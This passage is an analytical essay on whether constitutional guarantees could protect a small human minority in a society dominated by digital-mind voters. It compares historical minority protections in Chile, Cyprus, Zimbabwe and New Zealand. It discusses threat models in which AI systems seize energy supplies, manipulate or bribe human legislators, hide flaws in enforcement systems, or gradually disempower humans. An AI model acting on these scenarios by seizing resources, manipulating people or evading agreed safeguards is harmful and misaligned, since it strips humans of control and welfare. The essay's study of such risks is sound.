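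### Chile and the constitutions of outgoing rulers

General Augusto Pinochet's government wrote Chile's 1980 constitution to outlast military rule. When Pinochet lost a 1988 referendum on staying in power, with 44% of the vote, his supporters kept several protections. Nine senators were appointed rather than elected. Elected seats came in pairs, and a list of candidates needed more than twice the votes of its nearest rival to win both, so the right could take half the seats with little more than a third of the vote. Many important laws needed supermajorities, and the elected president could not dismiss the heads of the armed forces.

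It took more than thirty years to remove these protections, and at each step the change needed votes from the political right:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1989 | More elected senators, which diluted the appointed ones, and an end to the ban on Marxist parties |
| 2005 | No more appointed or lifetime senators, and the president regained the power to dismiss military commanders |
| 2015 | A proportional electoral system replaced the paired seats |
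| 2022–2023 | Lower thresholds for constitutional amendments and for many important laws |

By 2005, the Chilean right had strong reasons to agree to abolish the appointed Senate seats. After fifteen years of center-left presidents, the appointed senators no longer reliably favored the right and might soon help its opponents. Pinochet had also given up command of the army in 1998, and his arrest in London later that year weakened him further. The constitution itself is still in force after 46 years, while the typical national constitution since 1789 has lasted less than twenty.

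Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, treat Chile as one example of a common pattern. Using data from around the world since 1800, they show how outgoing authoritarian elites have used electoral systems, appointed legislators, federalism, legal immunity, constitutional courts and supermajority rules to protect themselves under democracy. The resulting democracies hold free and fair elections, but their rules favor people who were rich and powerful under authoritarian rule. A Daily Maverick review applied this definition, with some reservations, to South Africa.

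Albertus and Menaldo's work suggests that such rules seldom disappear quickly. In an article reposted by Vietnam Human Rights Defenders, they write that democracies can reform these constitutions but that doing so is "not easy or common". Reform tends to follow a major crisis or economic shock, when mass protest gains the support of a discontented part of the elite. Chile fits this pattern in that it lowered its thresholds after the huge protests of 2019. Its 2005 reforms fit less well because no comparable crisis preceded them.

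Like these elites, humans would be outgoing rulers, and they could write the first constitution of a mixed society before digital minds had any votes. But the elites in the study usually kept their wealth, and Chile's right also kept millions of voters, enough to compete for the presidency and win it in 2010. Ten million humans among 990 million digital voters could never win a presidency that way, and their share of wealth might shrink every year.

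Who takes part in the bargain may also matter. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) offers statistical evidence that constitutions made through inclusive agreements among political elites improve the liberal side of democracy in their early years. South Africa's constitution came from such an agreement, unlike Chile's. If humans wrote the rules before any digital mind could object, they might get stronger guarantees, but the digital majority might have less reason to respect them.

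### Which explanations survive the comparison?

| Protected group | Share of population | Guarantee | Entrenchment | Who enforced it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Cypriots | About 18% | 30% of House seats, separate majorities on some laws, a vice president's veto | Basic articles unamendable | A mixed court and three guarantor states | Collapsed after three years |
| White Zimbabweans | About 3% | 20 of 100 seats | Unanimity for seven years, then 70 votes | Courts, with no outside force | Lawfully abolished in 1987 |
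| Anglo-Indians | Under 0.05% | Up to two appointed members in the lower house, and others in the states | Expired unless renewed every ten years | Nobody apart from parliament | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Māori | About 18% | Seven seats at present | None | Voters and coalition partners | Still exist after 159 years |
| White South Africans | About 12% | Five years of shared government, and a bill of rights | Two thirds of the Assembly to change the rights | Constitutional Court | Shared government ended early, rights remain |
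| Supporters of Chile's military regime | 44% of the 1988 vote | Appointed senators, favorable elections, supermajorities | Three fifths or two thirds of both houses | Army, courts and right-wing legislators | Removed in stages over more than 30 years |

Six countries are too few to measure how much any one feature matters, especially when they differ in so many ways. They are also not a fair sample. Cyprus's arrangement is famous because it failed, and quotas that work attract less attention. Negotiators also tend to offer the strongest guarantees where they most fear violence, so strong guarantees would tend to accompany collapses even if they didn't cause them. But a few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as that privileged or obstructive minorities always lose their protection.

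The white seats were a visible privilege, which gave Mugabe an easy argument against them. But visible privilege cannot explain why power-sharing in Cyprus collapsed sooner, because Turkish Cypriots had only about 1.7 times their proportional share of House seats. Wyoming has also kept its two senators despite its tiny population. Americans may tolerate this because Wyoming's voters are not a distinct people with a history of ruling the others. Humans would be such a people, and some digital citizens might remember being human property.

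Obstruction explains the loss of protections better in Cyprus than elsewhere. Zimbabwe's white members lost their seats even though they could obstruct almost nothing, and Chile's right kept its protections for decades while obstructing a great deal. Bosnia's entity voting has also lasted, because the members who use it can block its repeal. Humans who used their veto sparingly would give the majority less to complain about, but they could not count on keeping the veto in return.

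Protections that are harder to repeal do not always last longer. Māori and Turkish Cypriots made up about the same share of their countries' populations. The Turkish Cypriot guarantees could not legally be amended, yet they lasted only three years. The Māori seats have survived since 1867, although a simple majority could have abolished them at any time. Entrenchment can still delay repeal. Zimbabwe's government waited until the law allowed it to act, and Chile's center-left spent years looking for votes it did not have. The Māori seats probably lasted because they never stopped the majority from governing, so few governments thought removing them was worth a fight. Cyprus suggests that a frustrated majority can be pushed to act unlawfully when it has no lawful way to change a rule. Guarantees for humans should therefore be amendable with human consent, whereas the Cypriot guarantees could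 not be amended even if Turkish Cypriots agreed.

An expiry date can make a bargain possible, as it did in South Africa, because a majority may accept protections for seven years that it would reject if they were permanent. It may also make the majority more patient. Both effects would be weaker with digital minds, because seven years would be a much longer wait for the fast ones. And if the digital population doubled every year, humans who began as 1% of the voters would be less than 0.01% when the protections expired, and would have far less bargaining power than when they made the agreement.

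Chile's largest reforms came after Pinochet had left the army, which is consistent with protections falling once they lose their guarantor. In Zimbabwe, Britain had arranged the settlement but kept no troops there to defend it. Cyprus still had all three of its guarantors when its constitution collapsed, but Greece and Turkey supported opposite sides, and Britain would not enforce the constitution against either. When Turkey prepared to invade in June 1964, President Lyndon Johnson warned it not to. Turkey invaded ten years later, after the military government in Athens backed a coup on the island. Turkish troops have protected Turkish Cypriots in the north ever since, in a separate state that only Turkey recognizes, but they did not restore the reserved seats or the separate majorities. A foreign power that intervened to protect an outnumbered humanity might likewise keep people safe but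 divide the country.

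## Why would a digital majority keep to the bargain?

Three foreign guarantors could not preserve Cyprus's constitution, and an outnumbered humanity might not have even one. Without one, humanity's safeguards would depend on the digital majority. Digital citizens might keep to the safeguards because they thought them fair or were better off with them. If neither was true, the safeguards would last only as long as the majority had no practical way to break them.

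### Would digital citizens think the safeguards fair?

Shulman and Bostrom start from two principles. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have equal moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came to exist, so a mind copied in a second has the same moral status as an identical one that took twenty years to grow up.

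Anyone who accepts both principles cannot defend human privilege just by saying that humans are human. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favoring humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy, and urge people to consider how similar views were once used to justify oppressing human groups and abusing animals. Digital citizens in the invented country could ask the same question about a constitution that gives each human vote 25 times the weight of theirs.

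The principles leave some room for unequal rules. Bostrom and Shulman note that two beings of equal moral status need not get the same treatment in every respect. For example, if somebody illegally made a huge number of copies of a digital mind, the law might remove the incentive for making them by limiting their political power.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing limits on digital minds' reproduction and voting power by asking whether we would accept them for humans in a similar position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably ration births or make parents post a bond to cover the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. Similar limits on digital minds may be acceptable too.

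This test supports limits on copying more clearly than it supports a human veto. Making clones share one vote would apply the same rule to everyone who makes clones. Giving everyone else a permanent veto would also restrict clones who were created lawfully and had to live under the same laws. A narrower veto might pass the test. For example, if the clones did not need to eat, other people would reasonably want a veto over covering all the farmland with solar panels.

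People might also defend human privilege as loyalty to their own community, just as states spend more on their own poor than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds who work as administrators, advisers or assistants would belong to the community too, and might be closer to us than human strangers on the other side of the world. They do think a lasting privilege for humans could be defensible as a compromise, and compare it to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But these examples are better arguments for supporting a minority than for giving it power. The British monarch, for example, can formally refuse a bill, but none has done so since 1708.

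The way humans obtained their safeguards could also be unfair. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation with a mind much like an adult human's, who cannot vote, own property or even develop political views. They argue that this wrongs her because she has a strong interest in having a say over the rules she lives under. Digital citizens in the invented country can vote, so their complaint is weaker. But if humans wrote the constitution before any digital mind could vote, its first digital citizens would have been in Emma's position. Asking digital voters to ratify the safeguards later would meet the objection, but they might refuse.

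### What does equality require when one side always loses?

Humans can argue for these protections on better grounds than their species. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends democracy as a way of treating people publicly as equals when they disagree. Members of a permanent minority, which he calls a persistent minority, have no real part in shaping the society they share. This can be oppressive even if the majority means well, because it may misunderstand what the minority needs. For example, digital voters might sincerely believe that two hours of electricity a day is enough for a household.

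Christiano's argument applies to any minority that always loses, whether human or digital, so digital citizens could accept it without accepting that humans matter more. But it shows only that a persistent minority should sometimes prevail, and a veto over every bill would go much further.

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that simple majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do, because it lets losers break up the coalition that beat them. Suppose digital parties A and B have 40 seats each, humans have 20, and the assembly must divide 100 units of electricity. Any two blocs can pass a division. If A and B take 50 each, humans can offer A 60 and keep 40. B can then offer humans an even split, which leaves A with nothing, so A needs a new partner too. Because any coalition can be broken up this way, the winners have a reason not to treat the losers too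 badly.

If a division needed 81 votes, all three blocs would have to agree, so the existing division would probably stay. That would suit humans who began with 50 units, but those who began with none would still get none, because A or B would have to give something up and could refuse. In McGann's view, supermajority rules protect those who favor the status quo, and they may already be privileged.

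The argument is strong when coalitions shift, but a permanent minority faces a majority coalition that stays together. If the 80 digital members vote as a bloc, they can take all 100 units, and humans cannot tempt any of them away. McGann's objection to supermajorities would still hold, but simple majority rule would no longer be a better alternative for humans.

In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) argue that no majority should be able to override individual liberties or the democratic process, but that election winners must be able to govern and legislative majorities must be able to pass ordinary laws. By this standard, a constitution could protect humans' right to vote, but a human chamber that could reject any bill would be hard to defend. Giving 20 seats to 1% of the voters would resemble the extra representation for thinly populated areas that they criticize.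 They allow that a minority veto could be justified if it protected fundamental rights or the democratic process.

Electricity for homes is an awkward case because it is not among the liberties they list. They also criticize the US Supreme Court for striking down laws on wages and working hours in the early twentieth century, and a court that struck down energy laws to benefit 1% of voters could expect similar criticism. Humans would have to convince digital citizens that food, warmth and breathable air come before every other right, since people must be alive to vote or speak freely.

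Levitsky and Ziblatt also dispute Barry Weingast's claim that stable democracies need strong restraints on majorities to keep powerful minorities from revolting. Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and New Zealand have fairly few such restraints, yet they are stable and highly democratic. One reason may be that losing an election in a rich democracy is seldom a disaster. Wealthy people there often have strong conservative parties to vote for, and they can move their money abroad.

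Humans in the invented country could not win an election with 1% of the vote, and they could not move their farmland. They would have much more to lose than a rich Norwegian, which strengthens the case for restraints. But Weingast's argument concerns minorities that can overthrow a democracy, and humans might be too weak for the digital majority to see any need to appease them.

### Would digital citizens gain from keeping the bargain?

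A majority that thought the safeguards unfair might still keep them if doing so meant giving up very little. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources: humans get everything, digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources get everything, or those minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

If digital minds received 99.99% of all wealth and humans received 0.01%, someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the economy vastly larger. If total wealth grew a millionfold, the human share would be 100 times all the wealth that exists today.

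Such a small share would hardly be worth a fight. Seizing it would raise digital minds' share of resources from 99.99% to 100%. If they cared only about their expected share, a one in 10,000 chance of losing everything would cancel the gain. Bostrom and Shulman later tentatively suggested that present-day humanity might control a larger share, such as 10%. Humans would be more comfortable with that, but digital minds would be more tempted to take it, since the risk of losing everything would have to reach one in ten to cancel the gain.

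The compromise works only if the economy grows enormously. In today's economy, 0.01% of resources would not feed humanity. Until that growth came, the land and energy that humans use could be valuable to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical example in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy that supports ten million humans could support 1.2 billion digital minds, more than the invented country's whole digital population. If digital minds kept copying themselves until most of them lived at subsistence, some would always need the human share.

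Another difficulty is that the split protects whichever side turns out weaker. Both sides have good reason to accept it while neither knows which will be stronger, but a digital majority that has already won no longer needs that protection.

Trade might give digital minds a more lasting reason to leave humans in peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes preventing a war between humans and AI systems by letting the systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In the paper's model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

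Enforceable contracts let the two sides play a smaller game many times. Each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade favors peace in human societies. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today.

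The result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which is valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and note that including it would generally require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. At one exchange a day, 1,667 exchanges take about four and a half years. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as more than 4,500 years.

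Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that, because of comparative advantage, human labor could stay valuable even if AI systems were better at every task. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do them because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, digital minds with better uses for their chips might pay humans to maintain servers.

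This works only if humans do not use up whatever digital minds are short of. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, so a shortage of chips would make human workers attractive. They do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. The invented country's electricity law suggests that energy is already scarce there. Humans could sell land and other property instead of labor, but they could sell each asset only once.

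Even a minority that the majority profits from may not be safe. Salib and Goldstein mention that inquisitors in Portugal targeted the richest Jewish merchants to extort their wealth, and the country drove out much of its commercial class. Their model also assumes limits on copying. They oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because a population of cooperating copies could remove the incentives for peace. The invented country has 99 digital voters for every human, so those incentives may already be gone there.

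A digital majority could also keep the peace with humans without keeping their veto. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts and property without a vote, because governments would lose by taxing them too heavily. A digital majority could treat humans the same way, abolishing their chamber but continuing to trade with them.

Once human labor is worth little, trade gives the majority almost no reason to keep the bargain. The 0.01% share could last longer, because it never depended on human work. But the majority would have to keep paying it, either from conscience or because seizing it was too risky.

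### What would stop a majority that wanted to break the rules?

A constitution is self-enforcing if the people in power have their own reasons to obey it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If both groups resist whenever the ruler violates the rights of either, the ruler cannot gain from a violation. But resistance is risky, and the ruler can rob one group and keep the other's support by sharing the proceeds with it. A clear constitutional limit helps because both groups can see when the ruler has crossed it and can expect each other to resist.

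In this model, humans could not defend their safeguards alone, because a digital government would not need their support. Some digital citizens would have to defend the safeguards too, and they would have most reason to do so if they feared losing their own protections next. A small digital party might reason that a government able to ignore the electricity guarantee could ignore other guarantees too. The party would worry less if everyone saw the guarantee as a special privilege for humans.

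*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* adds that a self-enforcing constitution must serve the interests of every politically important group. With 1% of the vote and little economic power, humans might no longer be politically important.

Officials can restrain a government as well. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* argues that rulers have historically respected rights because they needed administrators to carry out their policies. If human engineers ran the invented country's power grid, they could refuse to cut off homes, but digital engineers might have no objection to doing it.

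*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could remove most restraints of this kind, even if machines cannot vote. Governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could do the same. With automated security forces, it would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. And if AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, people might be unable to understand them without AI help. Humans could then still have a legal veto but no means of defending it.

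Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. People organize against technologies they fear, and the conflict can slow or reverse a change that looked inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's objection is convincing for the early years, when the economy still needs human workers, but much weaker for a country where humans are 1% of the voters and do little of the work.

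*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after AI matches human abilities are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up technological progress. But humans would still need some way to enforce an early agreement after they had become weak.

Digital citizens could also escape a human veto by leaving. Slapin, in *Veto Power*, finds that a veto gives real power only when leaving is extremely unlikely. Small European Union members have sometimes used vetoes to override much larger members in treaty negotiations. In other international organizations, threats to leave or to expel a member matter more.

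In the invented country, the digital citizens' ability to leave would limit what humans could demand. If moving to servers abroad cost digital citizens 5% of their income, they would leave rather than accept a deadlock that cost them 10%. Leaving might be expensive at first, because data centers and power stations are much harder to move than software, but it would become cheaper as other countries built data centers. If they left, humans would keep their veto and their land but lose most of the taxpayers who funded their income payments.

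Humans might try to make breaking the bargain more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI systems if they seized power. AI systems would gain so little from taking a 0.01% share that even an unreliable threat might deter them. But digital citizens would find it hard to see humans as partners in a fair constitution if humans had rigged their data centers to explode, and a false alarm could kill millions of digital citizens.

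### Could humans build the majority's loyalty?

A safeguard would have to survive many political crises. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened at their historical rate, but sped up to a digital timescale, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose human societies have had one such upheaval per century. If a digital society ran a thousand times faster, it would have ten a year, or 800 in an 80-year human life. A safeguard with a 99% chance of surviving each one would have about a one in 3,000 chance of surviving all 800.

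Bostrom and Shulman suggest providing the necessary stability with "treaty bots", AI systems designed to enforce an agreement permanently. In the invented country, a treaty bot might control the switches on the power grid and refuse to cut homes below the guaranteed supply, even if the assembly ordered it to.

Both sides would have to trust any system built to enforce the bargain. They could build it together, but digital engineers might hide a flaw that humans could not detect. Humans could instead design it themselves and let the digital side inspect it. This would work only if humans could build a system capable enough for the job, and Bostrom and Shulman expect many such jobs to require at least human-level intelligence. Humans could use AI systems to help, but they would then have to trust those systems.

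A treaty bot that nobody can corrupt may also be impossible to correct. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could enforce a tyranny, and they warn against making too many specific, permanent choices early. A treaty that guaranteed humans a fixed supply of electricity, for example, might leave them with far too little in fifty years. Cyprus's constitution had a similar fault, because the two communities could not change its basic articles even by agreement. A treaty bot should therefore accept changes that both sides approve, although someone could then try to manipulate the human side into approving them.

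Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well, want to uphold the bargain and design later generations to want the same. These minds would consider the safeguards fair and oppose anyone who tried to break them. If they held 60 of the 80 digital seats, the electricity law would fail by 80 votes to 20 without any veto.

Supporters of other causes could create voters too. Suppose 800 million of the 990 million digital voters support the bargain and do not copy themselves, while the other 190 million double every year. The bargain's supporters would lose their majority in just over two years. Loyal voters would therefore protect humans only if the country also restricted copying.

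Designing digital minds to respect human interests also raises an ethical objection. Many people would be troubled by a plan to engineer children's genes to give them particular loyalties, even good ones, because it would bypass the children's own judgment. Shulman and Bostrom see two important differences with digital minds. A programmer has to give a new mind some set of preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. And a digital mind might hold such a loyalty without the guilt or inner conflict it could cause in a person.

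Their first answer works better for minds built from scratch than for emulations, which start with human opinions that a designer would have to remove. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company that made Emma deletes her belief that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems. They call this brainwashing and argue that any later consent based on it is morally objectionable.

Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to give an AI system particular motives, but they agree that engineered consent may not protect a mind. If designers built digital citizens to support the safeguards, that support would be poor evidence that the safeguards were fair. It might be more defensible to create minds that keep promises and care about weaker groups but are free to decide that a human veto goes too far, though they would be less reliable allies.

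### What if humans gave the safeguards away?

The digital majority could obey every rule and try to change human minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AI systems might find humans easy to persuade. Human members could come to believe that rationing electricity was good for their voters, and the law would pass with their consent. Voters might not object, especially if they relied on AI systems for news, advice and companionship, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

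Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting extremely persuasive AI systems, or requiring people to deal with them through special interfaces or "guardian AIs". A guardian could warn a human member about a misleading argument. But humans would have to know that the guardian was on their side, which might be as hard to check as the loyalty of a treaty bot.

The digital majority might be able to buy human votes as well as win them by persuasion. If each of the 990 million digital citizens contributed one dollar, they could offer $90 million to each of 11 human members. Bribery laws might prevent that, but the majority could instead openly offer to pay every human voter to give up the veto forever. A contribution of $1,000 per digital citizen would provide $99,000 for each human voter. An elderly person might reasonably accept, but later generations would lose the protection without having agreed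 to the sale. A constitution could let humans waive their veto for a single law or a few years, but forbid them to sell it permanently.
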